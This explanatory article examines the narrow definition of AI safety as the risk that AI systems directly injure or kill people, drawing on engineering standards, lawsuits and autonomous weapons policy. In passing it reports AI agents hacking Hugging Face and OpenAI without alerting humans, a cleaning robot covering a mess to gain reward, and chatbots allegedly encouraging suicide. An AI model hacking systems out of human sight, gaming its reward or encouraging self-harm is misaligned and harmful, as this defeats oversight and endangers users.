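# Defining AI Safety as the Risk That AI Systems Directly Harm or Kill People

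## What the definition says and what "safety" meant before it

AI safety is a field of research, and an aim of public policy, concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. People disagree about which harms the term covers. In policy debate it often has a narrow meaning, the risk that AI systems directly harm or kill people through autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or loss of human control. This definition summarises common usage and does not come from a particular statute or author. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), defends the main alternative, a broad definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. Under this definition, a biased hiring program is a safety problem, as an armed drone is.

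### Three restrictions

The narrow definition covers only injury and death, so it excludes harms such as a lost job or a leaked medical record. The harm must also be direct, which means a short causal path from the AI system to the injury, though the exact test is disputed. The definition includes only four routes to such harm. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision on each one. Cyber-attacks are attacks on computer systems, and biological threats are pathogens or toxins that somebody makes or spreads with an AI system's help. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' or users' direction and they cannot readily correct or stop it.

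The list of routes excludes even some direct injuries. In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond sorted known incidents by who was harmed, drawing on a January 2023 workshop held by Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence. In one case, a robot punctured a can of bear spray and sent a group of people to hospital. The robot injured people directly, but it was not a weapon, attacked no computer and spread no disease, and only a very generous reading would count the accident as a loss of human control. Read literally, the narrow definition excludes this accident and most self-driving car crashes. Another of their cases, a hiring system that learns to discriminate against women, is excluded whatever the route, because it injures nobody.

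The reverse case, a route to harm without a known injury, occurred in the summer of 2026. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. This was a cyber-attack and arguably also a loss of control, but it did no known harm to ordinary people, according to AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in a newsletter sceptical of predictions of extinction. The episode still falls under the narrow definition because that definition concerns risk, and the hacking was a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm but is not itself the harm.

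The definition sets no minimum scale of harm, so it covers both a drone that kills one person and an engineered pandemic. This is easy to miss because many people who use the term narrowly have mass death in mind, and some laws add a severity threshold below which a risk does not count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that AI safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. That is narrower than the definition, which has no such restriction.

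### What engineers mean by safety

The sentence "AI safety is the risk that..." sounds backwards to an engineer, because safety means being free of risk, or free enough of it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The narrow definition instead names the risk that safety work addresses.

Risk in this tradition combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In the simplest version one multiplies the two:

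risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing a thousand. Both have an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year. The engineers' formula sets no minimum scale of harm, and neither does the narrow definition. The equal tolls leave open whether people should be equally willing to live with the two systems.

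Engineers usually start from a specific hazard. Habli's example is a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. An engineer can ask how often the system will meet fog, how often it will then misread the sign, and how bad the resulting crash would be. Habli considers this difficult but feasible for a system with one defined task. It is much harder for general-purpose AI, because developers often avoid specifying a purpose or context, and the firms that deploy a model often cannot inspect it or its training data. Most of the worry about biological threats and loss of control concerns general-purpose models, so the likelihood of those harms is very uncertain. Habli adds that risk is in any case not an objective quantity, because it rests on uncertainties that are hard to quantify.

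The word "unacceptable" also means that somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, for whom, and in return for what. Einarsson and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the criteria are fairly clear. The aircraft should arrive with its passengers unharmed and without damaging the environment. For AI they list several candidate standards. A system might be safe if it harms no one, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or even if it merely has the potential to do less harm in future. A self-driving car that crashes somewhat less often than human drivers do would meet the standard of doing less harm than what it replaces, but not the standard of harming no one.

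*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the dominant view of harm in safety science, the discipline that studies accidents in fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. This view includes harm to human health, property and the environment. Safety assessments have traditionally prioritized direct, immediate and often physical harms: death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological trauma. They also cover conditions that lead to such harms, such as a cockpit display so crowded that the pilot reacts too late. The same conception underlies international standards such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

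Compared with this baseline, the narrow definition keeps health and drops the other two. If an AI-assisted attack wrecks a power company's turbines and hurts nobody, a safety engineer records a safety failure, but under the narrow definition the attack matters only for the injuries it might have led to. The two also treat causes differently. Habli wants causation understood broadly enough to include an AI system that only advises a doctor, who then makes the decision. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a core assumption of system safety is that design choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. Engineers must also analyse the setting in which people use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it.

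The narrow definition and the older meaning of "safety" differ most over intent. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes. But a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen intends the harm, as does a criminal who uses one to shut down a hospital's computers. By this rule, much of what the narrow definition lists is security work, while loss of control and accidents involving weapons most clearly remain safety work.

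### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli measure how far "safety" has moved from its engineering meaning. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that ideas about harm tend to widen over time. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder conduct, such as single or unintended acts.

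Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has expanded both sideways, to new kinds of harm, and downward, to milder ones. One sideways expansion covers injustice. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an "expansive" definition, and its list of safety-related harms included discriminatory hiring algorithms, the erosion of democratic institutions and poor labour practices among the AI industry's suppliers. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". The other sideways expansion covers human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. The downward expansion is in health, where researchers now propose to test language models for their effect on users' moods and mental wellbeing, while older practice looked for trauma or burnout. Fearnley and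 Habli attribute these changes largely to the technology, because a chatbot that converses, adapts to its user and reaches millions of people can do kinds of harm that a signalling system cannot.

The narrow definition is only partly a return to the older meaning. It does remove injustice and the milder psychological harms. But Fearnley and Habli list loss of control, meaning a superintelligent AI pursuing goals at odds with human values, as an example of creep, so one of the four routes is an addition to the engineering baseline. The definition also largely leaves out ordinary machine accidents, which were the centre of that baseline.

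Fearnley and Habli classify extinction as a new kind of harm, which is open to question. Safety engineers have been concerned with death from the start, and the death of everyone seems to be the same harm on a larger scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning, which accident investigators never had to consider. That is a fair point about a future in which people survive under the direction of machines. It is less convincing for a future in which the machines kill them, because only the cause of the harm would be new. The paper's evidence is also limited. Fearnley and Habli compare a definition with a selection of quotations and do not count how often people used "safety" in each sense. They establish that the wider uses exist in government, research and industry, but not how common each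 has become.

They decline to judge whether the change is progress. The benefits they see include a fuller view of risk and more pressure on developers to specify which harms they have considered. The drawbacks include disputes within the field and the danger that a word covering everything becomes "operationally meaningless". They also think that a definition confined to traditional safety science may miss real harms from advanced AI.

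### From extinction to guardrails and back

The phrase "AI safety" grew out of worries about catastrophe. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published after the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team left in 2024, dates the phrase to about a decade earlier, when researchers feared that an advanced AI would develop a hostile agenda of its own, deceive its makers and destroy civilisation. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, is hostile to the field but gives a similar account of its origin. Torres traces it to the study of existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, and gives a pivotal role to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Torres also claims that the field's traditional purpose was to secure a "posthuman" utopia. Many who work on AI safety today would reject that charge, and the field's origin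 in worries about catastrophe does not depend on it. Some scholars now use a longer name for the original concern. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write of "AI existential safety", the prevention of risks from AI whose moral significance equals or exceeds that of human extinction.

This complicates the account of concept creep. Extinction is a late addition to the meaning of "safety" if we start from safety science, but the term "AI safety" referred to extinction from its first uses and later came to cover everyday harms.

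*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought the phrase closer to ordinary engineering. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and people could work on these without holding any view about superintelligence. In its running example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess to be rewarded for a clean floor.

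Over the same years, as lenders, employers and police forces adopted AI, specialists in AI ethics (the study of whether AI systems and their uses are fair, legitimate and respectful of rights) warned about bias. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, "safety" took on a meaning that ordinary users could see for themselves. Its developer and competing firms had trained their models on much of the internet, including falsehoods and abuse, so they added "guardrails" to reduce lies, bias and hate speech in the output. Axios calls these patchy fixes. They sometimes overcorrected. For example, an image generator tuned to show more diverse professionals might produce an all-Black group of American founding fathers. Critics on the right took such results as proof of political bias, and Elon Musk pushed for a version of AI safety that meant removing the guardrails.

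Governments took up the term at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Fearnley and Habli report that the summit's discussion paper grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with bias and disruption to labour markets among the societal harms. Without the societal harms, the list is close to the narrow definition. The summit's Declaration kept the wider scope. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that it stretched safety beyond threats to "life and limb" to human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". American texts diverged in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most capable models, differ on what safety is,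 so a model might count as safe under the bill but not under the Blueprint.

In early 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quoted Yudkowsky objecting that extinction and bias are different risks. The dispute over narrow and broad definitions has continued since. In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* described a split between AI safety and AI ethics that was increasingly visible in public debate.

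It reached many more people that autumn. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, as The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Their opponents used "safety" in the engineers' sense. Andrew Ng, who helped to launch Google Brain, wanted safety work to address "practical engineering problems", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety was "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More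 Science Fiction Than Science’*.

The narrow definition does not match the concerns of any one camp in this dispute. Texas Public Radio lists autonomous weapons among the concerns of the AI ethics camp, and distinguishes those it calls "safetyists" by their fear of machines beyond human control. The Nation complains that talk of rogue machines distracts from killing by AI that obeys its orders, such as Lavender, a tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to list people to kill in Gaza. Both fears are about people dying, and both fall within or close to the four routes. Biological threats divide people differently. AI as Normal Technology accepts that the world is badly underprepared for pandemics and that AI can make the danger worse, but objects to treating this as an "AI safety" problem for developers to solve by training better-behaved models.

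## What makes a harm direct

An armed drone directly harms the person it shoots. "Direct" is harder to apply when people act between the AI system's output and the injury, as they do in at least two of the four routes. Somebody has to make and release a pathogen, and a cyber-attack usually has a human attacker behind it. Requiring that no human take part would exclude some of the narrow definition's own examples, but a looser meaning may include harms that the definition's users want to leave out.

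Five cases bring out the problem:

- A self-driving car hits and kills a pedestrian.
- A language model explains to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, and the terrorist makes it and releases it.
- A criminal uses an AI system to write ransomware, which is software that locks computers until the owner pays. It shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another one.
- A person dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.
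- An insurer's algorithm wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, and the patient goes without it and dies.

The bioweapon, ransomware and insurance cases are hypothetical. Self-driving cars have killed people, and courts are now hearing claims that chatbots contributed to suicides.

### Four tests

Under the strictest test, a harm is direct only if no human act comes between the system and the injury. The self-driving car passes because its software steers and brakes, and nobody else has to act for the pedestrian to die. The bioweapon and ransomware launched by a criminal both fail. The suicide also fails because it is a human act.

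An AI agent that picked the hospital and broke into its computers unprompted would pass this test. The law may still hold a person responsible. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, covered a ruling in August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States. The court held that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", even when an AI agent carries it out. It is harder to decide which person did the accessing.

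The result in the insurance case depends on whether an employee approves each refusal. If so, a human act intervenes. If the software sends refusals automatically, the patient may die because people did nothing, and the test has no rule for omissions. On one reading, then, an automatic insurance refusal is a more direct cause of death than instructions for a bioweapon.

Material contribution is a looser test, and some American AI laws use similar wording. The system must have played a substantial part in causing the injury, but other people may have played a part too. Lawyers often start by considering whether the injury would have happened without the system. In the terrorist and ransomware cases, the answer depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with other available means. A model contributes little if it repeats a textbook, but a lot if it corrects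 mistakes that would have ruined the attempt. The insurer's algorithm contributes materially if the treatment would have kept the patient alive.

The suicide is the hardest case for this test. Illness, family and circumstances may all have contributed, and nobody can check what would have happened without the chatbot. But a cause can be substantial without being the only one, so the test doesn't exclude the case in advance.

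Some people who call a harm "direct" mean only that it is physical. This usage describes the kind of harm, and it repeats the definition's restriction to injury and death. It excludes the hospital's locked computers and the patient's unpaid bill until somebody's health suffers. It includes the suicide, because any death is a physical harm.

The last test is foreseeability, or whether a careful developer could have expected the harm. The answer depends largely on how specifically one describes the harm. Developers can foresee that some cars will crash, that criminals will want ransomware and that claims software will make mistakes. They can rarely foresee which user will kill somebody, unless their own monitoring has flagged that user. Foreseeability also has little to do with the length of the causal path. An economist can foresee that automation will put some people out of work and later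 damage their health, but few would call that direct harm.

| Case | No human act in between | Material contribution | Physical harm | Foreseeable | Within the four routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal self-driving crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, in most crashes |
| Bioweapon instructions followed by an attack | No | Yes, if they gave real uplift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ransomware that shuts a hospital | No, if a person launches it | Yes, if the AI system gave real uplift | Only if a patient comes to harm | Yes | Yes |
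| Suicide after long chatbot conversations | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Wrongful denial of medical cover | Only if no employee approves it | Yes, if treatment would have worked | Only if the patient's health suffers | Yes | No |

Only the crash clearly passes all four tests, and it lies outside the four routes. The bioweapon, one of the definition's own examples, fails the strictest test because a person carries out the attack. The material contribution test includes the bioweapon, but may also include the suicide and the insurance refusal. Also requiring the harm to be physical and foreseeable does not reliably exclude either. None of the four tests, alone or combined, picks out the cases that the definition's users have in mind.

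### What a defender can reply

A defender of the narrow definition can answer that directness is only one of its requirements. The suicide may well be a direct harm in the sense of material contribution, but the definition still excludes it because it did not happen through any of the four routes. This reply is consistent, but a defender who gives it concedes that the word "directly" does not exclude the suicide, and so needs another reason for choosing these four routes. The number of people who could die is an obvious candidate, although the definition sets no minimum.

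The defender might instead distinguish between giving people the means to do something and changing what they want to do. The terrorist already wants to kill, and the model supplies an ability he lacked, whereas a chatbot that reinforces despair affects what the person wants. But the allegations in court involve both. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and also gave people information about how to harm themselves.

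The law of negligence does not clearly separate the two cases either. Courts have often held that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the injury, which would favour the developer in the terrorist case. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked may still be liable for a burglary. A developer that releases a model able to guide a biological attack plausibly falls under this exception, but so might one whose chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager.

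### Counting human steps

If a harm can still be direct after one intervening act, one could limit the number of acts allowed. *On Defining "Killer AI"* (Summers and Coronado, 2023), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, proposes such a rule. It defines a killer AI as a system that, by design or by circumstance, "directly lead[s] to physical harm or death". "By circumstance" covers systems that nobody built to hurt people, such as self-driving cars. The definition doesn't list the routes to harm, so it shows how much a definition can do with only directness and physical harm.

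Summers and Coronado separate physical systems from virtual ones. A car or an armed drone can hurt someone without further human help, so they treat directness as obvious there. A virtual system such as a chatbot or a hiring algorithm only produces output, and something else has to turn that output into an injury. They call each such step a "reaction". It must involve a decision by someone or something outside the system, it must depend on what came before, and the next stage must depend on it. A virtual system is directly responsible if the number of reactions falls below a threshold that rises with the potential severity of the harm. In symbols:

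n < T(s)

Here n is the number of reactions, s is the potential severity, and T(s) is the threshold for that severity. The four levels of severity, in ascending order, are harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many.

Their main example is an experiment in which a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery algorithm to look for toxic compounds, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Summers and Coronado count two reactions between that list and a death, because somebody has to synthesise a weapon and then deploy it. Such a weapon could kill many people, so the threshold is high and the system would probably count as directly responsible.

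Summers and Coronado also apply the rule to the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017. A coroner's inquest found that recommendation algorithms on Instagram and Pinterest had filled her feeds with content that romanticised self-harm and suicide. Summers and Coronado count the suicide as one reaction and do not count her distress separately because she did not choose it. Under the rule, one reaction is always few enough, so the algorithms were directly responsible. They infer from the inquest that the companies bore some responsibility, but an English inquest does not decide civil liability.

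By this reasoning, the chatbot suicide is also direct. A draft diagram in the brief shows a case much like the insurance refusal, in which biased decision software rejects a victim who can then no longer provide for themselves. So a definition can require direct physical harm, as the narrow one does, and still easily extend to cases that the narrow one leaves out.

The rule also has weaknesses. Summers and Coronado give no numbers for the thresholds and would have a committee of developers, academics and legislators decide case by case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thresholds are 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the four levels of severity. An insurer's software rejects a claim, an employee approves the rejection and a hospital then turns the patient away, which makes two reactions. If the software handles cancer treatment, its errors can kill, so the threshold is 4 and the harm is direct. If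 it handles physiotherapy and can only prolong one patient's pain, the threshold is 2 and the harm is not direct. The causal path is the same in both cases, so whether the rule counts a harm as direct depends on how much we care about the outcome as well as how close the system was to it.

The counting is also uncertain. Summers and Coronado treat synthesis as one reaction because a chemist can gather ingredients and equipment in any order. But the chemist must have the ingredients before mixing them, so one could just as well count two. In its legal argument, the brief explains proximate cause as "but for" cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened otherwise, though lawyers usually distinguish the two. "But for" causes go back indefinitely and include the invention of the computer. Lawyers use proximate cause to decide which of those causes are close enough to matter, which is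 the distinction relevant to the word "directly".

### Accidents, misuse and structure

A different criticism is that searching for the nearest cause is the wrong approach. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the common division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those in turn shape the technology.

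An Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash for the first time in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash passes the strictest test of directness because no human act came between the software and the impact, although the acts that mattered most came earlier.

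The crash is still a direct harm, but it shows that directness is a poor guide to prevention. A regulator that looked only at the last step might have demanded better cameras, which would not have helped with the brake disabled.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main example is a possible nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles more closely could make a government fear losing that ability and so escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without any malfunction or misuse, and without autonomous weapons taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the scenario's plausibility "remains to be seen". If it happened, the deaths could far exceed those from any car crash or hospital attack, but the narrow definition would leave them out because the path from the AI to the deaths is long and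 isn't one of the four routes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that in cases of accident or misuse, one agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, could have greatly reduced the danger by behaving differently. In structural cases, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. One could therefore call a harm direct when a single developer or user could have prevented it. This reading includes the bioweapon and the ransomware but excludes the nuclear crisis, along with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of job losses and monopoly. It fits the narrow definition better than the ban on human acts does, but it still counts the suicide as direct if the developer could have built a chatbot that ended the conversation or called for help.

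The three labels overlap in practice, as the Uber crash shows. An insurer's wrongful refusal could be an accident if the software misread a form. It could also be structural if refusals save the insurer money and few patients appeal. The parties to a lawsuit may even dispute whether a harm was an accident or misuse.

### The lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. His parents describe ChatGPT as a defective product and allege that it encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied this. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that, to the extent that the death had any "cause", Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had "directly and proximately" caused or contributed to the harm.

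*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, not all of which concern deaths. By late November 2026, the best-known cases had produced settlements and procedural rulings, but no verdict on whether a chatbot had caused a death.

In one of the earliest lawsuits, the court never reached that question. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and those of several other families. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed her case, giving the parties 90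 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. A San Francisco judge brought 13 of them together early in 2026, including the Raine case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026); National Law Review counts 12. The coordination lets one court handle shared evidence and legal questions but does not decide who is right. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

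A federal court is hearing a related suit about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. This ruling was also procedural.

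Newer complaints sometimes include official findings, which can make their other claims look better established than they are. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop her medication over about 25 days and then dismissed her symptoms. According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found a low level of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* points out that neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) cites the boy's family as the source for the claim that police investigators identified long philosophical exchanges with AI as a contributing factor in his suicide.

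Suits over users who killed other people resemble the bioweapon case much more closely. Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claim that ChatGPT encouraged or enabled the attack. OpenAI has answered with two of the tests of directness. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product at all (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

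If courts accepted the argument about factual information and set no limits on it, it would also protect a developer whose model gave accurate instructions for making a pathogen. People who want bioweapon misuse to count as direct harm therefore have reason to want an exception, and they would have to explain why that exception does not also cover a school shooting.

Foreseeability is harder to argue in the case of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker killed eight people, including her mother and half-brother, and then herself. One lawsuit claims that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI says it deactivated the account and learned only after the shooting that she had opened another. Thirty further complaints, filed in September, allege that the company's safety team recommended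 telling the police but its public relations side overruled them. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Even if the plaintiffs prove what OpenAI knew, they will have to show that a warning would have prevented the attack.

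On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their primary charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Because this charge concerns misleading statements, it may not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states' examples of harm include suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, but also bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so the suits include harms that the narrow definition excludes.

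Another objection to liability does not depend on how direct the harm is. FIRE cites the case of two people who, in 1988, relied on a guidebook, ate mushrooms that it wrongly called safe and needed liver transplants. The book contributed materially to a foreseeable physical injury, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because the threat of liability could inhibit people from sharing ideas. FIRE wants similar protection when chatbots provide information, but accepts that the argument may apply differently when chatbots act as companions or agents.

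Social media companies have already faced a jury over a similar chain of events, in which a product's design affects what users do and the users come to harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict shows that a jury can blame a company for harm that results from a user's own repeated choices, although the case did not concern a chatbot or a user's death. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next cases chosen for trial ended in settlements or withdrawals, including two that Snap settled during jury selection in the autumn.

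## Autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks and biological threats

Autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks and biological threats usually start with someone who intends harm, but the AI system has a different role in each. An autonomous weapon picks a target and attacks it. A cyber-attack damages computers, and people die only if something they depend on, such as a hospital, stops working. With a biological threat, the AI system typically gives advice and a person does the laboratory work.

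### Autonomous weapons

A weapon can kill someone while working as intended, whereas a car or medical device that kills someone has usually gone wrong. Whether a death caused by a weapon is a safety problem depends on who chose the target and whether the laws of war allowed the attack. Those laws let soldiers kill enemy fighters but forbid them to target civilians. The narrow definition includes neither factor, so under a literal reading, a lawful strike on a tank crew and an unlawful strike on a market are the same kind of harm.

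The best-known definition of autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current wording, under which an autonomous weapon system is one that, after someone activates it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. The original 2012 edition said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current edition omits the word "human", although the directive still defines an operator as a person.

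A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. An autonomous weapon therefore need not contain anything people would now call AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition.

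The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same test. ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The ICRC adds that the user launches the weapon against a general target profile and can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

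The similar definitions lead to very different rules. The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and would strictly limit the rest. The American directive bans nothing, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Department of Defense expects a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 edition, explains that a new autonomous weapon needed a demanding review by senior officials unless it qualified for an exemption. It adds that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. A drone that hunts soldiers without further instructions would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal,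 but could in principle pass the American review.

Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which has no agreed meaning. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment changes with the setting. This is a reasonable defence, since a person has little time to think when a ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while they may have plenty when a drone is circling over a town. But this flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a commander used too little judgment.

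### Who chose the target

Real weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. Just Security gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but software made some of the later decisions. Each drone could adjust its course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets through its camera, and detonate on impact.

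The autonomy of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is more disputed. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which STM denies. The intended function of the Russian V2U is less doubtful. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

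An army can also change a weapon's category by changing the orders for its use. Anduril, an American defence company, sells a drone called the Altius that can complete a mission by itself while an operator supervises. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, but a commander who dropped the approval step would make it autonomous without altering the machine.

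Just Security also describes a hypothetical case that the directive does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. So far a person has selected the target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones broke the laws of war.

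The harm in these cases is difficult to measure. Counting the deaths would first require settling whether the Kargu-2 in Libya was autonomous, and most of the evidence comes from armies, manufacturers and campaigners with an interest in the answer. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used.

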